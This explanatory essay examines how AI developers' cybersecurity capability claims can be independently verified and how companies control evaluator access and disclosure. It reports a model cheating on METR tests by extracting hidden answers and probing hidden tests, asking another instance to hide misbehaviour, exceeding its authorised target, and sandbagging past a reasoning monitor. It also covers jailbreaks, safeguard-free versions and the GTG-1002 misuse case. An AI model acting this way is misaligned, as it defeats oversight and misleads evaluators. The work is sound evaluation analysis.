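# Independent verification of AI security capability claims and company control of disclosure

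## Security capability claims and what it takes to check them

Companies that develop advanced AI models publish statements about what those models can and cannot do in computer security, such as whether a model can find software flaws or turn them into attacks, and how it compares with human specialists. A company that makes such a capability claim usually also holds the model, the test records and the list of flaws. Independent verification means that someone the company does not control checks the claim, using evidence they can examine themselves.

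On 7 April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a general-purpose language model. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, a technical post by Anthropic staff, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) wrote that the model could find and exploit previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. They also wrote that engineers with no security training had asked it to produce an attack overnight and had a working one by morning. They said Anthropic had not trained the model specifically for this work, and that the ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and autonomy.

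Anthropic did not put the model on general release. *Project Glasswing* (2026), the launch page for the company's restricted access programme, lists eleven partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, that were to use the model to find and fix weaknesses in their own systems. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also received access. Anthropic set aside up to $100 million in usage credits and promised a public report within 90 days. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) later explained in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that one of the main reasons for caution was the model's skill at building attacks, which had worried them more in internal testing than its skill at finding flaws. In October 2026 Anthropic announced that the Glasswing members would move into one tier of a wider programme that qualifying security professionals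 can apply to join.

### Flaws, exploits and fixes

A vulnerability is a flaw in software that an attacker could use, and it can be very small. The oldest one Anthropic described in April had been in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, for 27 years. When two computers exchange data over the internet, the receiver can report which stretches of data have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. OpenBSD checked that the end of a reported stretch was plausible but did not check the start. It also compared positions in the data by subtracting one 32-bit number from another and checking the sign of the result, which works only if the two numbers are within 2^31 of each other. If an attacker reports a false start about 2^31 away, the subtraction overflows, and OpenBSD treats the same position as both below one number and above another, which should be impossible.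 It then deletes the only entry in its list, tries to attach a new entry to the deleted one, and crashes.

That flaw lets an attacker crash a machine remotely but not take control of it. An exploit is the working code or sequence of steps that uses a vulnerability to compromise a system, and some vulnerabilities are much harder to exploit than others. Mythos Preview found a 16-year-old flaw in the video library FFmpeg that Carlini and colleagues thought would be hard to turn into a working attack. They also describe a flaw in FreeBSD, another operating system, that has a complete exploit. FreeBSD's file-sharing server copied up to 400 bytes of an incoming request into a space with room for 96. The exploit spreads its instructions over six requests and adds the attacker's key to the machine's list of trusted keys, which gives a stranger full control.

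A zero-day is a vulnerability that the software's makers do not yet know about. Once they have published a fix, it becomes an N-day, which remains dangerous on every machine without the fix, and attackers can use the fix to locate the flaw. The distinction also matters when testing an AI model, because its training data may include an N-day but it cannot have memorised a flaw that nobody had found. In a few cases, Mythos Preview referred to published walkthroughs of the flaws it was attacking.

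Severity ratings grade the impact of a flaw as low, medium, high or critical. A common scale is CVSS, which runs from 0 to 10. In version 3.0, scores from 7.0 to 8.9 are high and anything above that is critical, according to the US National Vulnerability Database. Assessors can disagree about a rating. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026), a guide to its public record of findings, therefore distinguishes Claude's severity rating from an outside security firm's rating and the maintainer's own view. The maintainer is the person or group responsible for a piece of software, who receives reports of flaws and issues fixes.

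A CVE is a public identifier for one known vulnerability, such as CVE-2026-4747 for the FreeBSD flaw. According to the CVE Program's *Terminology*, CVEs let several parties discuss and correlate information about the same flaw. Organisations authorised by the programme assign them under its *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules*. A CVE therefore shows that one of these organisations has recognised a flaw as a distinct vulnerability, but not how serious the flaw is or how much of the work of finding it a model did.

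Security researchers generally follow coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which means telling the maintainer first and publishing details only after a fix or a deadline. Anthropic's deadline is 90 days for flaws it reports before the end of 2026. For reports from 1 January 2027, Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens the target to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for the rest, or to the release of a patch if that comes sooner. Full technical details generally come out 30 days after the patch, so that users have time to install it. Disclosing this way protects users but delays the evidence for any claim that rests on zero-days. On the day of the April announcement, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities Anthropic said it had found were still unpatched, and the company withheld their details.

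Testers also use artificial targets, which they can describe more freely. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to find and exploit a weakness in a prepared system to retrieve a hidden item, the flag. Each exercise tests one skill in isolation. A cyber range is a simulated network in which an attack takes many steps across several machines. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, describes a range in which the attack takes 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to takeover of a whole corporate network.

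### Five kinds of claim

An announcement like Anthropic's contains several kinds of claim, and evidence that confirms one may have little bearing on another.

The easiest claim to check is that a particular flaw exists. A checker needs the affected version of the software and the steps that trigger the flaw. If the flaw is a memory error, as in OpenBSD, tools such as AddressSanitizer detect the illegal access automatically, which leaves little room for dispute. Anthropic has described how it checked a bug that Claude found in the Firefox browser. One researcher reproduced it on a separate virtual machine with the latest release, two colleagues did the same, and the team then reported it to Mozilla, which maintains Firefox. Only that last step involved anyone outside the company. Logic flaws take more work to check because nothing crashes. A login page that admits the wrong person may be running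 exactly as written, so a reviewer has to establish what the code ought to do before calling it faulty.

Even a real finding is only one finding, and a developer who claims that a model succeeds at a given rate has to report the failures as well. The checker needs to know what counted as success, how many attempts the testers made, how much computing time and human help each attempt received, and whether anyone removed attempts before counting. Carlini and colleagues report that the run that found the OpenBSD flaw cost under $50, but that nobody could have known beforehand which run would succeed, and that the full thousand runs cost just under $20,000. The success rate also depends on the denominator. In another experiment, they gave the model 100 known Linux flaws, let it pick the ones that looked exploitable, and asked it to write exploits for the 40 it picked. Dividing the number of successes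 by 40 gives a rate two and a half times as high as dividing it by 100. Either rate could be correct, the higher one for flaws that the model selects and the lower one for the whole list, but a reader who sees only a percentage cannot tell which it is.

Checking a claim that a model outperforms people or other models requires a fair comparison. Anthropic wrote in April that AI models could now surpass all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities. To confirm this, testers would have to give people and models the same targets and record what each achieved in a stated time. Carlini and colleagues instead report that penetration testers, professionals who attack systems with the owner's permission, said that exploits the model wrote in hours would have taken them weeks. This expert estimate may well be right, but a timed trial would be better evidence. It is easier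 to equalise conditions between two models, but the checker still has to make sure that both had the same tools and computing budget, and that neither had seen the solutions in training.

A developer may also claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, often to support a decision to release it. This is the hardest of the five claims to confirm, because a single success disproves it but a failure shows only that the model did not succeed under those conditions. Results depend heavily on elicitation, which is the effort, tools and computing time that testers use to get a model to show its full ability. The AI Security Institute expected scores on its ranges to keep rising with more computing power than it had used. It also warned that a failure on its range for industrial control systems showed little about the model's skill with industrial equipment, because the model had got stuck in the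 ordinary office-computing part of the network.

Anthropic's post has a comparable case. Carlini and colleagues reported that, after several thousand scans of the Linux kernel, Mythos Preview had found a number of memory flaws, many of which an attacker could trigger remotely, but had been unable to exploit any of them because of the kernel's layered defences. This is informative as a record of those attempts. A claim that the model is unable to exploit the flaws would also require an argument that better tools or more time would not have changed the outcome. That argument would be more convincing if several independent teams had tried hard and failed. The teams would also have to rule out that the model had refused the task, and even then their conclusion would be limited by how much effort they had made.

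The final claim is that performance in tests carries over to real systems with working defences. Defences come in layers, and a test may include only some of them. Carlini and colleagues state that the exploits for zero-days in their post ran on fully hardened systems. For their comparison of exploit-writing on Firefox, however, they used a test harness that imitates one part of the browser without its process sandbox, the barrier that normally keeps a hijacked web page away from the rest of the computer. An exploit that succeeds in that harness has completed one stage of an attack, but further stages remain.

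Attacking a defended organisation also differs from attacking a hardened program, because staff watch for intruders and monitoring tools raise alarms. The AI Security Institute's ranges had no active defenders, and the model was not penalised for actions that would have set off an alert. The institute therefore said it could not be sure whether Mythos Preview would succeed against well-defended systems. It plans to build ranges with active monitoring and live incident response. Tests on those ranges would provide better evidence, and so would authorised attacks on working networks.

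### Disclosure, evaluation, verification and audit

The terms disclosure, evaluation, verification and audit are easy to confuse. Disclosure here means a company's release of information about its AI model, for instance in a system card, the report of test results and safety findings that a developer publishes with a model. It is different from vulnerability disclosure, which means reporting a flaw to a maintainer. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines the other three terms. Evaluation is any activity that measures, characterises or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that run them. In security work this mostly means a test on set tasks, which the developer may well run itself. Verification is the narrower activity of confirming whether a specific claim, commitment or property is true. An audit is a systematic process in which a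 qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims to give assurance that its statements are accurate or that it meets the applicable standards. The audits the paper proposes for leading AI developers must also be done by a third party with deep and secure access to non-public information.

Suppose a company states that its model wrote working exploits in half of its attempts. Running the attempts was evaluation, and publishing the figure was disclosure. If an outsider obtains the logs, repeats a sample of the attempts and confirms the figure, that is verification. An auditor would examine more of the company's records and might ask whether it had left other test runs unpublished, or whether it had followed its own rules on testing before release.

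Brundage and colleagues argue that disclosure alone cannot do what people expect of it. Many relevant details are legitimately confidential, and many take an expert to interpret. Readers can also rarely determine from published material the exact conditions of a test, or whether the company softened or left out unfavourable findings.

The April announcement is a convenient example because Anthropic published so much. The system card alone, for a model the company was not selling, ran to 244 pages, according to *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, a DeepLearning.AI newsletter article. The technical post explained individual exploits at length and included cryptographic digests of reports that Anthropic promised to reveal later. The central claim was that the model finds many serious vulnerabilities with almost no human help. In *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay published on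 Schneier on Security the same month, Bruce Schneier and David Lie noted that Anthropic had not said how often the model's unfiltered output flags sound code as vulnerable. Without that rate, they argued, outsiders could not tell whether the published successes were representative. A model that also produces thousands of false alarms still needs skilled people to sort through them.

Anthropic reported how often its contractors agreed with the model's severity ratings on a set of reviewed findings, but this does not measure how many false alarms the model initially produced. In the company's procedure, one copy of the model searches the code and writes a report, and another copy judges whether the reported flaw is real and interesting. Staff sort what remains, and human experts validate the most severe cases before anything goes to a maintainer. False alarms can be removed at every stage,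 so the final reports are a poor guide to the initial number. Anthropic has since defined a true-positive rate for its public dashboard as the share of findings confirmed as real among those that an outside firm has reviewed. The dashboard counts "candidates" separately, a wider category that includes every crash or hypothesis the model produced before any sorting.

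## Why a developer's own account is weak evidence by itself

A developer has a stake in what readers conclude from its security claims, because strong results help sell its models. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it called the model's cybersecurity performance state of the art and reported a score of 100% on the ExploitBench test. In the same announcement, it told businesses and subscribers when they could start using the model. Investors also read such announcements, and a company that seems to have the most powerful model can expect officials to listen when it comments on regulation.

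A developer can also benefit from a weak result. Large developers have safety policies that require stronger safeguards when a model reaches a capability threshold, such as the Critical level in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. These safeguards cost money, can delay a launch, and may make the product refuse requests from legitimate security professionals. A developer whose model is close to a threshold therefore has a reason to prefer the lower of two defensible scores, even if its sales staff would prefer the higher one. This can affect what the company publishes without anyone lying, because the people who design a test make many small decisions about it and may look harder for mistakes in results that disappoint them.

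### What readers can infer from silence

Readers might be able to correct for these incentives. If a company with good evidence would surely publish it, readers can treat missing evidence as bad news, and the company gains nothing by withholding it. Grossman's *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* and Milgrom's *Good News and Bad News*, both published in 1981, formalise this argument. In Milgrom's model, a salesman knows several facts about a product and may conceal any of them but cannot misstate them. The buyer hears his report, assumes that whatever he left out is as unfavourable as the report allows, and decides how much to buy. The salesman therefore does best by disclosing everything that matters.

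Economists use the term unravelling for a process in which disclosure by some firms gives others a reason to disclose. Suppose that the quality of firms' products is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that buyers pay a price equal to the quality they expect. If every firm kept silent, buyers would pay the average, 0.5. Firms above 0.5 would do better by proving their quality, so they disclose. Buyers then know that the silent firms lie between 0 and 0.5 and pay them only 0.25, so every firm above 0.25 discloses too. The price of a silent firm's product drops to 0.125, and the process continues until every firm but the worst has had a reason to disclose.

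This result depends on strong assumptions. *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, a research review by Dranove and Jin (2010), lists eight, including that disclosure costs nothing, sellers know their own quality, and quality has a single dimension.

If disclosure has a cost, c, unravelling stops early. Suppose every firm below some level t stays silent, so buyers pay t/2 for a silent firm's product. A firm at t earns t − c if it discloses and t/2 if it does not, so it is indifferent when t = 2c. With c = 0.2, firms below 0.4 stay silent and each receives 0.2. A firm at 0.35 is better than buyers think, but it would earn only 0.15 by disclosing. A firm at 0.05 benefits from staying silent because buyers overvalue its product. If the cost is 0.5 or more, no firm gains by disclosing.

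Disclosing the evidence for a security claim has drawbacks beyond the staff time it takes. Details of an unpatched flaw can help attackers, and test logs may show competitors how the company gets the best results from its model. Outsiders rarely know how large these drawbacks are, so they cannot work out which results the company would withhold.

The model also fails when nobody can check what a seller says. Milgrom's salesman has to be truthful, perhaps because he can demonstrate the product or because the law punishes false advertising. Without such a check, a firm at 0.3 can announce 0.9 as easily as a firm at 0.9 can, so buyers learn little from the announcement. Milgrom's buyer can even verify that the salesman has reported everything he knows, whereas readers of a system card may not know whether the company ran a particular test. *Persuasion under Second-Order Uncertainty* shows that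 unravelling fails when buyers are unsure what the seller knows, because a silent seller may have nothing to report. Dranove and Jin also describe models in which a duty to disclose all findings leads sellers to look for fewer of them, as when a drug company limits its studies of side effects.

A missing score is also harder to interpret when the capability is dangerous. Suppose the scale from 0 to 1 measures a model's skill at writing exploits. A customer that wants to test its own defences prefers a model at 0.9 to one at 0.3, so it takes a missing score as a sign of weakness, while an equally sceptical regulator takes it as a sign of danger. Unravelling requires buyers to agree on which end of the scale is bad, and these two audiences disagree. The developer may have withheld a low score to protect sales or a high one to avoid safeguards, and outsiders cannot tell which unless they know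 which audience mattered more to the company.

A developer may also worry that disclosure would hurt its whole industry. Dranove and Jin give the example of cigarette manufacturers, which were all reluctant to disclose the long-term harm of smoking, even if their own brand was less harmful than others, because disclosure would have reduced demand for every brand. A developer with a relatively safe model could have a similar reason to say little about the dangers of AI models in general.

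### Several honest numbers for one model

Even if a developer reports its results truthfully, the numbers depend on how it set up the test. A recent example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions. It doesn't test security, but tests of exploit-writing involve similar setup choices. An AI model plays the games through a harness, the software that shows it the state of the game and carries out its moves. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September 2026 by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports that Astra scored 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

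The harnesses differed in what Astra could remember. With the Standard harness, Astra carried forward only the notes it chose to write. The Provider Adapter preserved Astra's hidden reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so that earlier work remained available. The choice of harness affected the score more than the amount of reasoning the testers allowed. Even with the reasoning setting at "none", Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best result with the Standard harness. At low reasoning effort, its Standard score was only 17.5%. Someone could have quoted either 17.5% or 99.9% as a genuine result from an outside tester, depending on whether they wanted Astra to look weak or strong.

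ARC Prize publishes both sets of scores because they measure different things. The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, which makes comparisons fair. The Provider Adapter shows what a model can do with the memory features its developer designed for it. That is probably the better guide for a security assessment, since an attacker would use those features too. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is misleading. OpenAI reported a score of 99.9% in its launch announcement. According to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many reports, including TNW's own, compared this with the older GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. The newer model scored 62.7% on that harness.

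The definition of success can change a result even more than the harness does. In June, the outside evaluator METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", which is the length of task a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The test had more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. METR caught Sol cheating more often than any public model it had evaluated with the same harness. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. It also placed exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal information about a hidden set of tests.

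METR normally scores cheating as failure, which gave a time horizon of 11.3 hours (95% confidence interval: 5 to 40 hours). Excluding the attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours (13 to 11,400 hours), but it also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks. Counting those attempts as successes gave more than 270 hours. METR did not consider any of these a robust measurement.

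At 11.3 hours, Sol is about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer, whereas the highest figure would put it far ahead of Opus. Deciding how to score cheating is even harder in a security test, because a model that breaks into the test system to read the answer has failed the exercise but has also shown some skill at breaking into systems. METR published all three figures and explained the differences. A developer could have published any one of them with its scoring rule and still been truthful.

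### Reporting only the best results

Developers also choose which results to publish. In Milgrom's model, when a buyer can take in only a limited number of facts, the salesman reports the most favourable ones. This need not mislead a buyer who knows how many facts the salesman had to choose from, but readers of an announcement often do not know how many results the developer had.

Suppose a model writes a working exploit in 10% of its attempts, and the attempts are independent. After ten attempts, the developer has about a 65% chance (1 − 0.9^10) of having at least one success to show. The chance rises to 88% with 20 attempts and to more than 99% with 50.

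Suppose another model succeeds 90% of the time. It is almost certain to succeed at least once in ten attempts. If the developer reports only that the model wrote a working exploit, the stronger model is only about one and a half times as likely as the weaker one to lead to that report. If the developer had instead chosen a single attempt in advance and promised to publish the outcome, the stronger model would have been nine times as likely to succeed. The reader sees one working exploit in both cases, but it is much better evidence of reliability when the developer committed to a single attempt in advance.

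Similar selection can happen between versions of a model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. The site uses the Bradley-Terry method to score each model from its wins and losses and the strength of its opponents. They assembled data on two million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. In a sample from January to March 2025, they found that several companies were testing unreleased versions anonymously. Google had 10, and Meta had 27 shortly before it released Llama 4. A company could compare the private scores and release the version that did best.

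Each score depends partly on luck because it rests on a limited number of votes. The highest of several scores will therefore be too high on average, even if each score is unbiased. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of the model Aya-Vision-8B. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, with four other models between them on the leaderboard. They also entered two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. Some of the researchers had a stake in the matter because, as the paper discloses, they had submitted models from their own company, Cohere, to the leaderboard.

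LMArena, which operates the site, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It argued that the identical copies had overlapping confidence intervals, so their scores differed by no more than expected noise. It also objected that the size of the effect in the paper's simulation depended on a variance that Singh and colleagues had chosen arbitrarily. Another reason to discount the simulation is that the paper gives inconsistent figures for the gain, about 50 points for 20 versions in one place and about 100 points for 10 versions in another. LMArena estimated the gain at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes. It added that any provider could test private versions, that its policy had been public since March 2024, and that helping companies find their best model was good.

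LMArena had also said in an earlier reply that it published only the score of the model a company released. Simon Willison objected on his weblog that this did not address the main problem, which was that a company could test dozens of versions, publish the one with the highest score and hide the others.

The overlapping intervals do not remove this problem, because a company that picks the highest score benefits from this kind of noise. LMArena's better argument is that visitors keep voting after a model's release, so the advantage from a lucky score shrinks towards zero. But that correction depends on continued testing by people outside the company. If a developer tests ten versions in-house and publishes the best result in a system card, nothing corrects the number until someone tests the released model again. Dranove and Jin similarly report that when sellers can shop around for certificates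 and disclose them selectively, published product ratings can be biased even if every agency's estimate is unbiased.

### The case for relying on developers

Developers nevertheless know their own models best, an advantage that outside testers find hard to match. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (July 2026) explained why GPT-5.6 Sol had done so badly on the benchmark's puzzle games. OpenAI's researchers examined the model's attempts and noticed that the official harness discarded its private reasoning after every move. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the record exceeded 175,000 characters. The researchers switched on two settings that OpenAI uses in its own products, one to retain the reasoning and one to summarise long conversations. Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used about a sixth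 as many output tokens.

OpenAI wanted a higher score, but it was right that memory made a large difference, as ARC Prize's later results for Astra confirmed. A tester who didn't know this would have underestimated what the model could do in ordinary use, which could be a serious mistake in a test for dangerous capabilities.

Developers can also put the most resources into elicitation, because they control the computing power, can remove a model's safeguards for testing, and can start before outsiders have access. METR depended on OpenAI for a version of Sol without such safeguards and for access to the model's unedited reasoning. When the time-horizon test did not produce a reliable result, METR relied partly on other benchmark scores from OpenAI to conclude that Sol was not far ahead of existing models and did not meet the Critical threshold for AI self-improvement.

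Reputation gives developers a further reason to be accurate. Maintainers will soon stop reading reports from a company that keeps sending false ones. This incentive works well for claims that someone will eventually check, but less well where error and manipulation look alike. Dranove and Jin describe this problem for rating agencies, which may earn trust with accurate ratings and exploit it later.

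Developers also sometimes publish or share findings that embarrass them. METR credited OpenAI with detecting incidents inside the company and telling METR about them, including Sol's attempts to get another instance of the model to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. Such admissions deserve more weight than favourable claims, but some also serve the developer's interests. In the Astra announcement, OpenAI reported that Sol, without its production safeguards, had gone beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases in a new test, compared with 0% for Astra. This reflected badly on Sol but helped to promote its successor. Carlini and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had failed to exploit the Linux kernel remotely, which showed customers a limitation but was also reassuring for regulators.

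Developers' claims deserve the most trust when they say that a model can do something and publish a demonstration. Their knowledge and resources help them find the ability, and a single genuine success is enough to establish it. Admissions of harm are also fairly trustworthy if they do not help to sell another product. Success rates and comparisons deserve much less trust, because a company that knows its model well can still choose the most favourable of several accurate numbers.

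A developer that says its model lacks a dangerous ability is best placed to search for that ability, but it may benefit from not finding it, and outsiders cannot see how hard it looked. Claims about attacks on defended organisations also depend on how well those organisations' defences work, which even a developer that searches hard does not know.

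## How companies control what outsiders can learn

An outsider checking a security claim usually needs something that the company making the claim can grant or refuse, such as an account, a version of the model without safeguards, time to test the model before launch, or permission to publish. The company also decides which results go into its own report and often when the public learns of an accident. Most of these restrictions have a good reason, but some are broader than the reason requires.

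Developers generally treat outside testing as an addition to their own. A report from their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum (2025), assigns the main assessments of capabilities and safeguards to internal teams, with third parties supporting that work "where appropriate". Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of Humane Intelligence, said at a workshop described in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves".

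### Who receives the model

When Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview mainly to members of Project Glasswing, it also limited who could test its claims about the model. A few evaluators, including the AI Security Institute, had access, but most security researchers did not. According to Anthropic, many of the partners had used the model for several weeks before the announcement, but they had joined to repair their own software, not to measure how often the model fails. Amazon, Google and Microsoft also offer the model to other participants through their cloud services, so they have a commercial interest in its reputation.

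Anthropic imposed the restriction to prevent misuse and to give defenders time to fix flaws before attackers got hold of a similar model. The drawback became clear in June, after Anthropic published a progress report on the project. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier (2026) wrote that something in the figures looked wrong to him because developers had patched almost none of the reported flaws. He called Anthropic's refusal to release details a big problem. He also wrote that Mythos does not find flaws better than other models do. One of his readers replied that nobody could establish that claim either without the missing data.

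Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) describes a narrower restriction. The company argued that most of the risk comes from direct access, which lets a malicious user steer the model, and that someone who receives only a suggested patch or an alert can do much less harm. Business customers can therefore have the successor model, Mythos 5, scan code they own. They receive each finding with a severity rating, a confidence rating and a suggested fix, but cannot prompt the model.

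This arrangement could also help with verification. A customer could plant known flaws in a program, run the scan, and count the flaws it missed and the false alarms it raised. In April, Schneier and Lie had asked for a false-alarm rate. The test would measure the whole scanning product, including any filtering that Anthropic adds. It would not measure exploit-writing, the skill that had worried Anthropic more, which outsiders still need direct access to test.

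### How long testers have

Evaluators who do get access may have only a few days. SecureBio, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous biological capabilities, disclosed how long it had with GPT-6 Astra before the model's launch in September 2026. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, OpenAI agreed to five business days and SecureBio received four, or six days counting the weekend. SecureBio reduced the scope of its assessment. AEF-1, a voluntary standard for evaluators, states that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

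The problem extends beyond biology. Dave Kasten, head of policy at Palisade Research, which studies what AI systems can do, told NPR that outside evaluators often get just 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release, and that he expects this to get worse. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the AI Security Institute also reported having limited time to study whether Astra could evade monitoring, and it could not complete its tests on longer tasks with tools.

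Some evaluation work is hard to speed up. When SecureBio tested the earlier GPT-5.5 between 2 and 9 April 2026, three specialists with doctorates spent about 22 hours questioning it by hand. The team also ran each automated test at least ten times, which reduces the effect of luck on the scores. An evaluator with four days can still run prepared tests on more computers, but has little time to follow up a strange result or build a new test for an unexpected ability.

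Every week of delay costs a developer revenue, and a competitor may launch first. The final version of a model may be ready only shortly before release, so early results could describe a version that customers never use. Testers can start on an earlier version and repeat the most important tests on the final one, as SecureBio did with several versions of GPT-5.6 Sol. Launch dates can also move. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fortune (2026) that the company had delayed Astra by some weeks because it paused everything after an accident in July and then took extra time over safety. SecureBio still had only four working days with the model.

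### Which version they test

Developers protect a model with several safeguards, and testers may receive it with some of them still on. Separate programs called classifiers scan requests and answers and block dangerous ones, while training teaches the model to refuse. For the GPT-5.5 test, OpenAI switched off the biological classifiers but left the trained refusals in place. When asked to design DNA fragments that would evade the checks on orders for dangerous sequences, the model fully or partly refused 23% of attempts. In a set of protein-design tasks, it refused so often that SecureBio had difficulty drawing conclusions from the remaining answers.

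OpenAI gave SecureBio both the version of GPT-5.6 Sol intended for release and a version without trained refusals, which SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* calls "railfree". On the DNA screening task, the railfree version evaded a commercial screening program in most attempts, using a known but inconvenient method. The release version refused the task outright. If OpenAI had supplied only the release version, SecureBio would have learned that the model refused the task, but not what it could do for someone who got around the refusal.

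The version tested matters just as much in security. OpenAI compared Astra under ordinary safeguards with Astra under Daybreak Blue, an access level for vetted defenders. Astra completed 2.4% of requests to write a proof-of-concept exploit under ordinary safeguards and 92% under Daybreak Blue. A researcher with a normal account could test Astra carefully and still greatly underestimate its ability to write exploits. Even under Daybreak Blue, Astra completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced security work, because OpenAI continues to block work outside the programme's intended scope.

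The risk of misuse justifies keeping these safeguards on for the public, but it is a weaker reason to keep them on for a few vetted testers working on isolated systems. OpenAI made an exception for SecureBio, but outsiders may still see less than staff do. When OpenAI's own testers searched for jailbreaks, prompts that get a model past its safeguards, they could read Astra's reasoning and the company's internal safeguard policies. They found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits. Four private organisations with more limited access found none that met OpenAI's severity criteria. The difference in access may explain the different results, although OpenAI also had far more computing power and did not report whether its own discoveries met the same criteria.

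Seeing a model's reasoning is especially useful when the model might be sandbagging, which means deliberately doing badly in a test. METR wrote that the set-up for its preliminary evaluation of o3, an earlier OpenAI model, was "not robust to sandbagging by the model" and that METR had limited access to information about o3. The Future of Life Institute (2026) cites this in arguing that the European Commission should have wider access to models.

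In a later test, OpenAI told Astra to give wrong answers to questions on dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read only Astra's reasoning flagged fewer than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly 100% for Sol. So even full access to the reasoning may not be enough to catch such errors, and outsiders often have less than that. In the AI Security Institute's long simulated cyberattacks, up to 80% of the summaries of Astra's reasoning were missing.

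Developers treat their models' full reasoning as a trade secret because a competitor could use it to train its own model. A vetted tester could read it on the developer's computers without taking a copy. METR's access to Sol's unedited reasoning shows that developers can share such reasoning with outsiders when they want to.

### What testers may publish

A contract can also limit what testers tell the public. In 2025, OpenAI offered $25,000 for a single jailbreak that would get GPT-5 to answer all ten of the company's questions on biological and chemical hazards. Participants had to sign a non-disclosure agreement that covered their prompts, the model's answers and their findings. OpenAI had good reason to keep a working jailbreak secret, at least until it had a fix, but the agreement was broad enough to cover harmless findings too, such as how long the safeguards had withstood attacks.

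SecureBio has published narrower rules for its own work. A developer sees the draft report and can ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but it cannot remove unfavourable results. If SecureBio redacts something, it states whether the redaction materially affects its conclusions. When disclosure is appropriate, it also publishes its own report alongside the company's so that its findings are not taken out of context. SecureBio itself chooses to withhold some material, including hazardous details and the solutions to its private tests, which a developer could use to improve its scores.

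Rules like these work only if the evaluator can realistically refuse a bad contract. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now leads the AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power" and can almost dictate terms. An evaluator that turns down an offer may have nothing to test, while the developer can look for a less demanding evaluator or launch without one.

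### Which results the company publishes

In the Astra system card, OpenAI reports SecureBio's scores and explains which safeguards were off, but the sections on SecureBio's work do not mention that it had only four business days. This omission is hard to justify, because knowing the length of a test would not help an attacker. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a reporting standard, initially for chemical and biological tests, that would make such gaps easier to spot. The standard covers what an evaluation tests, how the developer conducted it and how the results affected the developer's decisions.

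The system card also contains information that makes OpenAI's headline figures look less impressive. OpenAI warns that Astra's 100% score on ExploitBench may be inflated because the model had probably seen some of the old flaws in training. In one task, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it was given, recalled a different published one, and used that instead.

Companies have better reasons for withholding some other details. OpenAI placed Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity partly because of tests in which its own experts had the model attack a browser and the core of an operating system. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours, but the experts then found that this copy lacked some of the public version's defences. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to the public version. In the operating system, it found a new flaw and used it to gain higher privileges within 12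 hours. OpenAI withheld the names of both products because they may still be unpatched.

Irregular, an outside firm that tests AI models for offensive security skills, reported more modest results. It found that Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for Sol, but saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. Its results and OpenAI's may not conflict, because the targets and computing time may have differed. But outsiders cannot compare the targets without knowing what OpenAI's were. A sealed report that the company could open after the fix would protect users until then and let outsiders check the claim afterward.

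OpenAI also keeps a fuller internal report on Astra's safeguards and publishes only a summary, because the details could help attackers. This is a reason to keep the full report from the public, but a few trusted reviewers could read it and say whether the summary is fair. OpenAI has already shared its detailed scenarios for biological attacks with selected third parties.

### The dispute over GTG-1002

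Developers also publish threat reports describing how attackers have misused their models. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025), Anthropic attributed a series of attacks to a Chinese state-sponsored group that it called GTG-1002. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90% of the tactical work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. The attackers persuaded the model to help by pretending to work for a legitimate security company.

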